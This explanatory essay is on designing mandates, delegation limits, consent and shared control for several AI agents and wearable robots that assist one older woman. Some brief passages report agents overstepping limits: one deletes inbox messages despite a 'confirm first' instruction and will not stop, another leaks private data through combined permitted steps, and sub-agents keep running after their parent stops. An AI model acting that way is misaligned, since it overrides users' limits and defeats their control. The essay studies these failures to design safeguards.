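# Keeping the wearer in control when several AI agents and robots assist one person

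## How several machines come to act for one wearer

Wearable assistance is help from devices worn on the body, such as powered prostheses, exoskeletons, extra robotic limbs, hearing devices, insulin pumps and smart glasses. Many of these devices now run an agent, which is software that chooses actions for the wearer without waiting for an instruction each time. A hearing aid that turns down background noise when its wearer walks into a restaurant runs a simple agent, as does an exoskeleton that pulls harder when its wearer is on stairs.

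The devices acquired this software separately. Hearing-aid makers have used machine learning for more than two decades to classify the surroundings and adjust the settings, according to *The Effect of Deep Neural Network Implementation on Speech Recognition, Listening Effort*. Wearable robots began as rigid machines for amplifying force, and engineers concentrated on sensing and on detecting the wearer's intentions only from about 2015, according to *Human Centric Embodied Intelligence for Soft Wearable Robotics* (Natividad and Yeow, 2026). Smart glasses came last. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) dates their merger with large AI models to 2023 and lists twelve representative products released between then and June 2026. In September 2026, Shanklin reported in *Meta's Muse AI agent is coming to its AI glasses* that Meta would put an agent on its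 glasses that could book a flight while the wearer jogs.

A person with weak hips and poor hearing can end up wearing several of these devices from different makers at once, without anyone having planned the combination.

### A staircase and a phone call

In this hypothetical example, a woman in her seventies wears a light hip exoskeleton, two hearing aids and AI glasses. Her phone rings as she reaches the top of a staircase down to a railway platform. Her equipment combines products and prototypes from different groups, but each device behaves as its developers describe.

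Her exoskeleton resembles the one in *User-Tailored Learning to Forecast Walking Modes for Exosuits* (Abbate, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026). It is a 2.7 kg exosuit, a soft exoskeleton with textile harnesses instead of a rigid frame. Motors on a waist belt pull cords that run to the thighs and help to lift each leg as it swings forward. A motion sensor on each thigh measures the leg's angle. A neural network uses about two seconds of these angles to estimate whether she is climbing stairs, descending them or walking on level ground, and to forecast which she will be doing over the next two seconds. The forecasts are more accurate than assuming the current estimate will still hold, possibly because people adjust their movements slightly before the first step. The suit reduces its pull when she starts down the stairs.

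The hearing aids pick up sound and, in some newer models, movement. *4D Sensor technology and Deep Neural Network 2.0 in Oticon Intent* (Brændgaard, Zapata-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the maker Oticon, describes an aid that treats walking as a sign that its wearer needs to be aware of her surroundings, and shifts the balance of sounds accordingly. This suits a wearer at the top of a staircase. When her phone rings, different rules apply. According to Phonak's *Why do I keep hearing phone notifications in my hearing aids*, calls always have the highest priority and the sounds around the wearer the lowest. Phonak explains elsewhere that any sound from the phone, even a keyboard click, switches the aids to their streaming program. The microphones stay on by default, so she does not lose the platform announcements altogether. She can take the call with a gesture such as a double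 tap on the ear (Moore, 2026, *Hearing Aids*).

The glasses are modelled on the prototype in *VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It streams sound and about one image a second from a pair of Meta Ray-Ban glasses to Google's Gemini model. Gemini answers aloud or, when a request calls for an action, hands the task to other software. If the wearer says she will ring back from the train, the glasses can send the message, put a reminder in her calendar and confirm both aloud while she looks for the next step.

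Within a few seconds, three devices have each made a decision about the same person on the same staircase without accounting for the other two decisions.

### Three layers inside the exoskeleton

A wrong decision is most dangerous in the exoskeleton, because it acts directly on the body. *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics* (Tucker, Olivier and colleagues, 2015) reviews the controllers of powered prosthetic legs and leg braces and proposes a general three-layer scheme, which fits the exosuit well.

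The high layer infers what the wearer intends. In the exosuit, this is the neural network that labels the current step as stairs up, stairs down or level ground. The middle layer turns that intention into a target for the device. It tracks where the leg is in its stride and sets how far the motor should pull the cord at that moment, with a larger movement for climbing and a smaller one for descending. The low layer drives the motor, comparing the cord's actual position with the target and correcting the difference many times a second. Tucker and colleagues place safety mechanisms under all three layers.

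The division explains a failure that is easy to misread. If the high layer labels a descent as level walking, the other two layers will carry out the wrong plan. The wearer then gets a pull she did not want, even though the motor works and the timing is right.

*Versatile Exoskeleton Control Supports Elderly Joint Energetics During Hip-Intensive Tasks* (Zhang, Divekar and colleagues, 2026) describes a hip exoskeleton controller that reduces that risk by adjusting its help by degrees instead of switching between modes. Each time a foot lands, the exoskeleton measures the angle between the thighs. People shorten their steps on the way down, so a small angle suggests a descent and gives a descent factor d close to 1, while a wide angle gives a d close to 0. The controller multiplies the torque that pushes the thigh backward by (1 − λd), where λ is a constant that sets the strength of the reduction,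 and leaves the torque that lifts the leg unchanged. An ambiguous angle therefore produces a partial reduction in help, whereas a mode-based controller might pick the wrong mode. The controller treats descent differently because descent needs little help from the hip but is strongly associated with falls in older adults, and mistimed or excessive torque can upset the wearer's balance.

The wearer has a layered controller of her own. Tucker and colleagues draw a loose analogy with the nervous system, in which the brain forms the intention, networks in the spinal cord generate the basic stepping pattern, and the muscles carry it out. Engineers use the term shared control when a person and a machine both determine the same action, as the wearer and her machine do at the hip.

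### Three ways to arrange the machines

The simplest arrangement is one device with an automated controller, and adding sensors does not change this. *Environment-based Assistance Modulation for a Hip Exosuit via Computer Vision* (Tricomi, Mossini and colleagues, 2022) describes a hip exosuit with its own camera to recognise stairs ahead. The exosuit is still one machine with one controller, and the wearer has only one maker to contact if it goes wrong.

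In a different arrangement, the devices work independently. The woman on the staircase wears an exosuit and hearing aids that are not connected. Each has its own sensors and its own estimate of what she is doing, and their effects combine only in her body. People end up with this arrangement by default when they buy or receive devices one at a time.

In the remaining arrangement, a component called the coordinator decides which agent or service acts, and when. A service is one kind of help, such as navigation or speech enhancement. In VisionClaw, for example, the wearer gives Gemini a spoken instruction, and Gemini sends the task to OpenClaw, an open-source program in which separate sub-agents handle email, web browsing, calendars, messages and files. The wearer may never learn how many agents acted on the instruction.

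Liu and colleagues tested the arrangement with 12 people, aged 28 on average, who did four tasks such as drafting an email from a printed paper and switching a smart lamp. Participants finished 13 to 37 percent faster than with glasses that could only answer questions or a phone agent that could not see. Four of the researchers also used the system in daily life, for 555 interactions. These results are decent evidence that people can hand over errands by voice, but none of the services moved anyone's body, so the study provides no evidence about a coordinator that can move the wearer's legs.

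In practice, a wearer can have both coordinated and independent systems. On the staircase, the glasses coordinate the message and the calendar, while the exosuit and the hearing aids operate independently.

### Autonomy, control, sense of agency and independence

People who discuss these devices often use "control", "autonomy" and "independence" as if they were the same thing. Four things need separate names:

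- Autonomy is the wearer's ability to act on her own choices. Engineers also use the word for what a machine does by itself, for which automation is the clearer term.
- Control in fact is how far her commands determine what the devices do, including whether she can stop them.
- Sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling an action. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, define it as an experience of volition and control, and an experience can be mistaken.
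- Independence is how much she can do without another person's help.

Suppose that before she had the exosuit, the woman went down the stairs holding her daughter's arm. She chose when and where to go out, and her daughter stopped whenever she asked, so she had high autonomy despite her low independence. With the exosuit she goes down alone, which makes her more independent. But if the suit sets how hard it pulls at each step and she can't change this partway down, she has less control over the help she gets than she had with her daughter.

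A wearer may well not notice that she has less control. Farhadi and colleagues argue that when a machine infers a person's intention accurately, its help feels like an extension of their will, and that poor inference leads to frustrating conflicts. If they are right, a suit that predicts her steps well could keep her sense of agency high, or even raise it, while her control goes down. Conversely, a wearer with a good stop button but jerky, badly timed help might feel that she controls nothing.

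Farhadi and colleagues want the human to lead the team by setting the goals, making the decisions at critical points and watching how the system performs, without issuing a constant stream of small commands. The wearer can hand over the details and keep her autonomy as long as she chose to do so and can take them back. Natividad and Yeow make this condition explicit when they say that the wearer must be able to understand, shape, consent to and override the assistance. They also call the wearer a "co-equal agent", which they acknowledge is a design stance that no current system has been shown to meet. The term fits a little awkwardly with their demand that users keep ultimate control. "Leader" seems the better description, because a person with the last word is not an equal partner.

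### What a second agent changes

With one machine, engineers have to reconcile the wearer's commands with the machine's, and they often do it with a weighted average. With two machines, they must also decide which machine should prevail. A small version of this problem already occurs in the hearing aids when the phone rings while she is walking, because walking is a reason to let in more surrounding sound and the ringing is a reason to stream the call. Phonak decided in advance that calls come first, whether she is on a sofa or a staircase. She can learn a fixed rule like this, which is an advantage. Harder cases would arise if the glasses began to send information to the exosuit. For example, the camera might show a staircase straight ahead while she is already turning towards the lift.

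Her attention is also limited, and each device that speaks or beeps uses some of it. Tucker and colleagues warn that sound cues can overload a person's hearing and might even mask an approaching car. Visual cues also have a drawback, because she needs to see where she is stepping. Yuan and colleagues note that glasses which offer help unasked can interrupt the wearer or act on an uncertain guess about what she wants. The problem is worse for someone who depends on sound to get about. In Harvard SEAS's *Can AI Make Wearable Technologies and Assistive Devices More Helpful?* (2026), the bioengineer Patrick Slade describes a navigation system that guides blind people past kerbs and obstacles through open-ear headphones. A user who took a phone call would have to listen for kerb warnings at the same time.

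With several devices, the cause of a problem becomes harder to trace. If the woman stumbles on the third step, the suit may have pulled at the wrong moment, the call may have covered the sound of someone hurrying past, or the spoken confirmation from the glasses may have startled her. Each device could have worked as designed. Even with a single device, the wearer may struggle to tell what it is doing. Slade points out that a motor can make movement harder when it is out of step with the person, which might feel to the wearer much like tired legs. Moore, a hearing researcher who wears a hearing aid, tried one with a vent that opened and closed automatically and did not always choose the right setting. Moore could tell when the setting changed because the vent made a cracking noise each time. A quieter vent would have been more comfortable, but its mistakes would have been harder to notice.

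Finally, a stop command may affect only one of the machines, or only part of one. The mute button in Phonak's app turns off the hearing-aid microphones but not calls or notifications, which the wearer has to manage in her phone's settings. So if the woman on the stairs presses mute to get rid of the ringing, she will still hear it, but without the amplified sound of the platform. The exosuit will also keep pulling at her thighs, because nothing she does to the hearing aids affects it.

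A coordinator could ease some of this, for instance by holding the call until she reaches the bottom. But it would be another agent, and its mistakes could affect every device at once.

### How much of this people have tried

The trials behind the staircase example are small, and each tested one worn device. Abbate and colleagues trained their network on five healthy people with an average age of 25. They ran the complete system, from sensors to motors, on one 28-year-old woman, who climbed 91 stairs and descended 72. The suit's estimates closely matched what she was doing, but the researchers did not measure whether its help made walking easier. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of their device on eight older adults. The energy that the wearers' own hips had to supply fell by 24.7 percent across walking, climbing ramps and stairs, and standing up from a chair.

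Hearing aids have far more users, but there is not much better evidence on how accurately their automatic programs identify the wearer's situation. Moore thinks many people probably leave the automatic program on most or all of the time. Studies have found small benefits from it in simplified listening tests, but Moore found very little published on its accuracy in real situations, so he could only rate the program between 5 and 8 out of 10.

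In this example, the effects of two or three such devices acting on the same person are therefore inferred from studies of single devices and from makers' own descriptions. Engineers have begun to link such devices. *StairNet* (2023) describes glasses built with a camera and a small processor to recognise stairs in front of the wearer, so that a robotic leg or exoskeleton on the same person could adapt to them. *Environment-Aware and Human-Cooperative Swing Control for Lower-Limb Prostheses in Diverse Obstacle Scenarios* (2025) proposes, as future work, connecting a powered artificial leg to smart glasses that follow the wearer's gaze. People look at the spot where they are about to put a foot a fixed time before it lands, so the glasses might show which stair the wearer is aiming for.

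## Deciding what each agent may do

Someone has to decide what each agent may do before the wearer puts on the devices. A designer starts by listing what each agent can sense, move, spend, and send or disclose, and whether the wearer can undo each action.

One product can contain several agents, as the glasses do when they hand errands to sub-agents. Each sub-agent needs its own entry, because a single entry for "glasses" would lump together an agent that looks up platform numbers and one that can delete her files. The exosuit needs only a short entry. The suit senses the angle of her thighs and pulls on both legs, and it doesn't spend money or send anything unless its maker adds a phone app.

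The column on undoing takes the most thought. She can delete a calendar entry but can't take back an email. A pull on the thigh fits neither case, because she can stop the next pull but can't undo the one that made her stumble. For devices that act on the body, it makes sense to record separately whether she can stop an action and whether she can reverse it.

In their survey of smart glasses, *From Seeing to Acting*, Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026) argue that an agent's authority should depend on how reversible its actions are and how far their consequences reach. They grade what glasses can do from L0 (recording) to L5 (supplying data for robots), and put "governed action" at L4. Glasses qualify for L4 only if the wearer can confirm and revoke permissions, the agents get no more access than the task needs, and the system monitors results, recovers from failures and keeps a log. Being able to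 book a flight, for example, is not enough. The scale is a proposal and is not based on trials with wearers.

Software could draft the inventory, because agents' digital tools come with names and descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model sort such tools by their consequences, such as spending, sending or deleting. When Yan simulated a ban on each kind of action, the model's sorting errors let through 14 percent of the tools that the ban should have stopped, so a person still has to check the inventory.

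### The mandate, field by field

While the inventory covers what an agent can do, the mandate records what it may do for the wearer, within what limits and for how long. In the theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) requires that the person authorise the mandate themselves and be able to revoke it. Even a thermostat setting meets both requirements, because someone chose it to give the device a task and can clear it at will. Phonak's rule that phone calls come first does not qualify, because the manufacturer chose it.

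A usable mandate has six fields:

- **Purpose** is what the help is for. "Help her lift her legs when she walks" does not cover collecting data on her gait for the maker.
- **Scope** is the list of actions, data and recipients that the purpose requires.
- **Limits** are amounts and conditions, such as a maximum pull, a spending cap or a duty to ask first.
- **Duration** is when the permission ends. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of many agents, recommends short-lived permissions for high-risk powers.
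- **Power to delegate** is whether the agent may pass work to another agent, and how many times the work may change hands.
- **Revocation** is how the wearer ends the mandate and how soon that takes effect. A sub-agent that has lost its connection may not get the news, so *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* also has the designer record the longest acceptable delay. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that sub-agents may keep running after the agent that launched them has stopped.

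Short time limits work better for permission to spend money than for an exosuit's permission to assist the wearer. If the exosuit's permission expired while the wearer was halfway down the stairs, suddenly losing help could be more dangerous than getting it for an extra minute. The exosuit's permission should instead end when the wearer next sits down or takes the suit off.

Revoking an agent's mandate also differs from switching the agent off. Ferreira points out that a vendor may run an agent whose mandate belongs to a customer. For example, the maker of the glasses could shut down their online service without asking the woman, and the maker's servers may keep running after she revokes her permission.

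A wearer will usually express her wishes in ordinary language, and the system has to translate them into specific limits and preferences. Ferreira's example is "take care of my travel", which might become a spending cap, a ban on unconfirmed bookings and a preference for punctual trains. Delegation can go wrong if this translation is wrong, or if a limit exists only as an instruction to a language model. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A limit needs a separate mechanism that blocks the action, such as a filter between the agent and the email account or a torque cap in the exosuit's motor controller.

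The mandate must also specify whose instructions the agent should follow. In Ferreira's scheme, an agent treats an input as a command only if it comes from an authenticated person or agent with authority, is addressed to that agent, and calls for action now. It treats anything else as information about the situation. If the camera sees a poster that reads "scan here to pay", the glasses should treat it as a fact about the station. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) similarly argues that developers should train agents to leave authority over social arrangements with their users, even when other agents or devices try to redirect the agents.

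### Authority may shrink but never grow

When one agent passes work to another, it cannot grant permissions beyond its own. Suppose the woman lets her glasses buy a train ticket today for up to €40, with her confirmation, and lets them delegate once. The glasses may then allow a travel sub-agent to spend €30 until noon, but they may not allow it to spend €50 or to act until tomorrow. *Mandato* (2026), a system of digitally signed mandates, also requires the sub-agent to keep the confirmation step. *DelegateGuard* (2026) requires the number of remaining handovers to fall each time, so this sub-agent cannot pass the job on again.

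If each handover were checked separately, the glasses could exceed the €40 limit by giving two sub-agents €30 each. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore requires that the budgets of sub-agents working at the same time total no more than the first agent's remaining budget. *Bounded Agents* (2026) applies such limits to irreversible effects as well as money.

Under this rule, the glasses cannot give another agent power over the woman's legs, because she never gave the glasses that power. If their camera detects a staircase, they may report it to the exosuit, provided she has allowed the two devices to share that information. The exosuit then decides what to do within its own mandate. A coordinator may command the exosuit directly only if the wearer separately grants it that authority.

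All of this comes from work on software agents, and applying it to worn devices is an inference. Even for software, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes narrowing permissions at each handover as a design intuition shared by a few early sources, not yet a settled consensus.

### When two permitted actions add up to a third

Suppose the woman lets her exosuit send her glasses data on how steady her steps are, so that the glasses stay quiet while she is struggling. She also lets the glasses text her daughter when she is running late. One afternoon the glasses text the daughter that her mother will be late because she is unsteady on the stairs today. The woman permitted both actions and neither device gained any authority, but she never agreed to share information about her gait with her daughter.

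The shrinking rule does not catch this because it compares each permission only with the one it came from and does not track information passed from one permitted action to another. A designer can fix this by labelling data with its permitted recipients, as *DelegateGuard* does. The mandate would then state that gait data may go from the exosuit to the glasses and no further.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested whether an agent would breach a user's consent through a combination of individually permitted steps. It did so in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only whether actions fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference, while a guard that tracked the combination of steps eliminated the breaches.

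Pandey and colleagues also describe a leak that is much harder to catch. Suppose a scheduling assistant may tell people when its user is free, but the user has not agreed to let the reasons for being busy affect which slots it offers. Two weeks have identical free slots, but one also contains a confidential interview. If the assistant offers different slots in the two weeks because of the interview, it has used the secret, even though its message mentions only free slots. To rule this out, they require the agent to disclose the same thing in any two runs that have the same request and the same permitted private information, which here is the free and busy times.

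A guard that watches one run at a time cannot enforce this condition without false alarms. A single run always satisfies the condition because there is no second run to compare it with, so a guard that never flags a compliant run can never flag any run. In a test, nine language models acting as guards approved almost every individual action, but flagged the problem when they saw both runs together.

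The woman's glasses could fail in the same way. If they had access to her gait data, they might offer a friend only afternoon appointments because their wearer walks badly in the mornings. The simplest protection is to withhold the data. A scheduling agent that receives only free and busy times cannot base its offers on anything else. This is less convenient for her, since the agent also cannot keep the hour after physiotherapy clear unless she blocks it out herself.

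### Confirming, setting rules or learning

A wearer can give consent by confirming each action, by setting standing rules in advance, or by letting software learn from her earlier choices. Frequent confirmation is tiring. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with coding agents and attributed 80 of them partly to users who had let the agent act without asking for confirmation. Some of these users had faced hundreds of confirmation requests in a session.

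Yan compared three designs in an experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven belonged to the assigned task, and seven went beyond it, for example by reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. In one group, the person had to approve each action. In another, a language model approved routine actions and sent the rest to the person. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

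| Design | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model reviews first | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. The gap between standing rules and approving everything remained significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the gap between standing rules and model review did not. The good result for model review also rests on the generous assumption that the model catches every unrequested action. Yan fixed the model's decisions beforehand, and it had sent all seven of these actions to the user.

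The finding is evidence against "ask" rules more than against rules in general. Participants had not requested either of the actions that involved private data, so a "never" rule would have blocked both without hindering the task, but only 10 of 35 people chose "never". People in all three groups also reported feeling highly in control, so a wearer's confidence in her rules is poor evidence that they protect her.

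Still, people want to approve some actions before an agent takes them. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students completed five tasks with OpenClaw, the program that carries out errands in the glasses prototype. After each task, they rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. Sending an email to a professor scored 4.65 out of 5, while the other four tasks scored between 2.40 and 2.85. Checking an assignment before submission scored lowest; it had the highest stakes but left the student to act on the answer. One student who had told the agent to send the email still thought it should have paused for review.

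Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning the user regrets the action even though the agent did it competently. They suspect that the combination of an irreversible action and an outside recipient matters more than the stakes. That seems plausible, but they compared only five tasks. The email also had the lowest success rating, so disappointment with the result may explain part of the reaction.

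In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts to list 23 ways in which agents disappoint their users, then asked 73 experienced users to rate them. Participants rated needless requests for permission only 1.93 out of 5 for severity, but they considered acting without asking both severe and hard to notice. On this evidence, an agent should ask when in doubt. However, only 14 to 17 people rated each failure, and nearly half of the participants were software engineers. A needless question delays an engineer at a desk by a few seconds, but it could make a wearer lose her footing on a staircase.

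A system that learns a person's preferences could interrupt them less often. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data they would share in imagined situations, then trained a system to predict their answers. It was right 85.1 percent of the time, and 94.4 percent when the researchers counted only its confident predictions. Accuracy was 66.9 percent without a record of the person's earlier choices. Wu and colleagues found that people were fairly consistent within a given context. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses their data, emphasises how much the answers varied between people and between contexts. Together, these findings suggest that a system should not carry a preference from one setting into another.

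An error rate of about one in seven might be tolerable for a suggestion, but it is too high for a decision to share medical data. Ferreira would let an agent learn to act better within its mandate but would never let learning widen it. Yan's proposal fits this limit well. After the user has approved several messages to the same recipient, the system could suggest a narrow rule for that recipient, which the user would accept or reject.

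None of these studies involved a worn device, so their lessons for the staircase are inferences. Asking her to confirm seems best for the few actions that reach other people or that she can't reverse, and the agents should wait until she is off the stairs to ask. Routine, reversible actions can run under an "allow" rule, and anything she never wants done needs a firm "never" rule. The exosuit can't ask about every step, so she has to consent to its limits beforehand.

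### A mandate for the staircase

The table fills in the mandate for the woman's three devices. The amounts and dates are invented.

| Field | Hip exosuit | Hearing aids | Glasses and sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help her lift her legs as she walks and climbs | Help her hear people, announcements and calls | Handle messages, reminders and train journeys |
| May sense or read | Thigh angles | Sound and movement | Camera images, speech, free and busy times |
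| May do without asking | Adjust its pull | Change programs; stream calls when she is off the stairs | Look things up; add reminders |
| Must confirm | Any increase in the maximum pull | Sending sound recordings to the maker | Every message and purchase |
| Never | Pull while she stands still; send gait data to the glasses | Turn off the microphones on stairs | Read bank records; delete files; command the exosuit |
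| Limits | Maximum pull from her last fitting | Volume ceiling from her last hearing test | €40 a day |
| Duration | Three months, ending only when she is seated | One year | One month; purchases expire the same day |
| May delegate | No | No | Once, to a named sub-agent |
| Revocation | Control on the belt | Button on the aid or phone app | Spoken command or phone; sub-agents stop too |

Filling in the table exposes gaps in the products. The entry on streaming conflicts with Phonak's calls-first rule, so the woman or her audiologist would have to ask a manufacturer to support it. Until some component enforces that entry, she has to silence her phone before she starts down. The table also doesn't cover what happens when two permitted actions conflict at the same moment, which needs a separate rule.

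### Carers, clinicians and days when she is less able to decide

The table works only if the woman can understand it, weigh it up and remember agreeing to it. She may manage this in the morning but not when she is exhausted or confused in the evening. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, defines capacity as the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. She might be able to decide who gets her messages but struggle to decide on a spending limit. The Act also presumes that people have capacity, and an unwise choice does not prove that they lack it.

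In supported decision-making, someone helps the wearer understand the options and express a choice, but the choice remains hers. In substitute decision-making, another person chooses for her. Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to give disabled people access to the support they need to exercise their legal capacity.

The case for support is especially strong when a machine moves the person's body. If the woman's daughter filled in the exosuit's mandate alone, the suit would pull at the woman's legs on her daughter's instructions. Support also works well when a mandate has separate fields, because she can decide the ones she understands and get help with the rest. A helper could let her feel the suit's strongest pull while she holds a rail, so she understands it better than she would from a number on a form.

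*Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) offers limited evidence of what older people want from such machines. The researchers showed four people in their seventies and eighties videos of a robotic cabinet and a mobile cart. Participants often wanted the machines to ask before moving and to announce what they were about to do, but they welcomed unprompted help when their hands were full. The study covered household machines rather than wearable ones and did not examine fluctuating capacity.

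Other people may have good reasons to set limits. A physiotherapist knows how much pull her hips can take, and an audiologist knows what volume would damage her hearing. When several parties set non-negotiable limits, Ferreira permits only the actions that all of them allow. This rule does not cover preferences, which the agent must not quietly average when they conflict. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes permissions that are valid only if several people approve. For example, raising the exosuit's maximum pull could require both the woman and her physiotherapist to approve, while she could lower it alone.

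Ferreira's rule gives every added party a veto. A cautious physiotherapist and a worried daughter could each forbid a few things for sensible reasons and together leave the woman with a suit that doesn't help her on stairs. The rule that authority may only shrink protects her from her machines but not from the people around her. Each outside limit should therefore include the name of the person who set it, the risk it addresses and its end date. The daughter's wishes should count as preferences unless the woman or the law has given the daughter more power.

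Someone who helps the wearer decide can steer her choice, perhaps without meaning to, and a wearer who depends on her daughter may find it hard to disagree with her. It is also unclear who should decide that the wearer is having a bad day. The glasses might infer confusion from her speech, but an agent that changed its own authority based on that guess would defeat the purpose of the mandate. It would be safer for the agent to postpone a purchase and suggest that she call someone she trusts.

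She could also decide on a good day what should happen on a bad one. This works well for spending, where she might ask the glasses to hold any purchase overnight. It works less well for the exosuit. If she agreed in March that the suit should help her down the stairs but refuses it in June while confused, her earlier consent is a weak reason to move her legs against her will. The suit should probably respect her refusal whenever she can sit down and wait instead. Refusing an insulin pump can be dangerous, so the pump needs a different rule.

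## Dividing control between the wearer and one machine

The mandate lets the exosuit adjust its pull without asking, but someone still has to set the rule for combining the wearer's effort and the suit's pull into a single step. Engineers call this rule arbitration. It turns the wearer's and the machine's commands into the device's action, and so determines how much of each movement is hers.

Losey, McDonald and colleagues (2018), in *A Review of Intent Detection, Arbitration, and Communication Aspects of Shared Control*, break the problem into detecting what the person intends, arbitrating and giving feedback. If the machine's own calculation counts as a separate step, a powered prosthetic hand goes through four steps, many times a second:

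1. Infer the goal. Electrodes on the forearm pick up muscle activity, and software estimates from it that the wearer wants to grasp the cup in front of the hand.
2. Compute the machine's command, such as how far each finger must close to touch the cup.
3. Combine that command with the wearer's own, which might be to close the whole hand gently.
4. Give feedback, for example a vibration that grows with the grip force, so that the wearer can correct the result.

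A mistake in the first step spoils the rest, and it is not obvious where to measure intention. Brain signals arise before the movement, but recordings from outside the skull are noisy. A force sensor in a handle gives a much cleaner reading, but only once the person has begun to push, and it can't show how they plan to continue. Some controllers are also built on the assumption that the force people produce reflects the force they want. Losey and colleagues advise caution with this assumption when the user has an impairment. It could easily be wrong for the woman on the staircase, who wears the suit because her hips are weak.

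### The blending rule

The simplest way to combine two commands is a weighted average:

output = α × machine + (1 − α) × wearer

The blending weight α is the fraction of the executed command that comes from the machine. At 0 the wearer controls the device alone, and at 1 the machine does. With more than one machine, someone would also have to decide how to divide α among them.

Suppose a wearer steers an extra robotic arm forward at 0.1 m/s. The machine has identified a cup to the left and commands 0.1 m/s in that direction. At α = 0.3, the output is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 m/s forward and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 m/s left.

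| α | Forward | Left | Overall speed | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.07 m/s | 0.03 m/s | 0.076 m/s | 23° left of straight ahead |
| 0.6 | 0.04 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.072 m/s | 56° left of straight ahead |

In both cases the arm moves more slowly than either command specified, and in a direction that neither specified. This is harmless if the wearer wanted the cup but aimed badly. But an average can be worse than both commands. If the wearer steers left around a vase and the machine steers right, averaging the commands with equal weights sends the arm into the vase.

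If the wearer doesn't want the cup, she can try to cancel the drift. At α = 0.3, she has to add a command of about 0.043 m/s to the right, because 0.7 × 0.043 ≈ 0.03. At α = 0.6, she would need 0.15 m/s, which is impossible if her commands and the machine's have the same maximum of 0.1 m/s. With equal limits, a wearer can cancel a full-strength machine command only while α is 0.5 or less. Above that, she needs another way to stop the machine.

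### Letting the weight follow confidence

A designer can fix α in advance or let the wearer set it, for instance with a dial. Software can also raise α as evidence for a goal accumulates, so that the machine interferes little until it has a good estimate of the goal and then helps a lot.

*Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance* (Downey, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) describes such a system, built for two people with tetraplegia (paralysis affecting the arms and legs). Electrodes in the brain recorded signals as they tried to move, and a decoder turned the signals into commands for a robotic arm about a metre away. The participants did not wear the arm, so any conclusion about worn devices is an inference.

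A camera identified objects on the table. For each object, the researchers had defined a good position for grasping and a cone-shaped zone, 25 cm long, leading to it. Outside the zone, the participant had full control of the hand's movement. Inside it, the machine's weight depended on D, the remaining distance to the grasp position, which runs from 1 at the outer end of the zone to 0 at the object:

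α = 1 / (1 + e^(11.6D − 6.9))

(Downey and colleagues use α for the user's share, so this is their formula with the shares swapped.) The machine's weight is about 1 percent at the outer end, 14 percent a quarter of the way in, 75 percent halfway and 99.9 percent at the grasp position. The participant then closed the hand and regained control of the arm's movement.

Both participants did much better with shared control. In a test of moving cubes from one side of a table to the other, the first succeeded in 78 percent of trials with it and 22 percent without. The second succeeded in 46 percent with it and none without. They rated the task's difficulty at 4.1 and 4.4 out of 10 with shared control, against 7.7 and 8.1 without. The researchers did not tell the participants when the assistance was active, but they could recognise it.

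The second participant also had to lift one of two cubes standing 10 cm apart, and the system was not given the target in advance. He succeeded in 92 percent of trials with shared control and 46 percent without, and lifted the wrong cube only once. If the system picked the wrong cube as his target, he could move away from it. This improved on an earlier arm by Katyal and colleagues, which took over completely near an object and did not let the user abort the grasp.

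However, Downey and colleagues' measure of certainty is really a measure of how close the hand is to the object. The system infers that a person wants the object once their hand enters the zone, and wants it more as the hand gets nearer. Under their formula, the machine has more than half the control once the hand is only about two-fifths of the way in. At the grasp position, a thousandth of the user's movement command gets through. The user can regain full control by leaving the zone, but this probably gets harder as the hand approaches the object.

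### Acting when there are several possible goals

A machine can also begin to help before it has identified the wearer's goal. Suppose there is one cup on the left and one on the right, and the machine initially gives each a 50 percent probability of being the goal. It can update these probabilities with Bayes' rule, which multiplies each goal's probability by how likely the wearer's latest movement would be if she had that goal, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. If a slight drift to the left is three times as likely when she wants the left cup as when she wants the right one, the left cup's probability rises to 75 percent.

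A machine that followed only the more likely goal would now steer for the left cup. A more cautious design weights the command for each goal by its probability. Suppose the command for the left cup is 0.08 m/s forward and 0.06 m/s left, and the command for the right cup is 0.08 m/s forward and 0.06 m/s right. The weighted command is then 0.08 m/s forward and 0.03 m/s left. The forward motion is useful whichever cup she wants, and the sideways motion stays small until her movements make the choice clearer. The blending rule then combines this weighted command with hers.

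If it never becomes clear which cup the wearer wants, the hand may end up between the cups. A designer can avoid this by having the machine choose the command with the lowest expected penalty instead of averaging the possible commands. A wrong grasp or a collision would carry a large penalty and a short wait a small one, so the machine would pause before reaching the gap.

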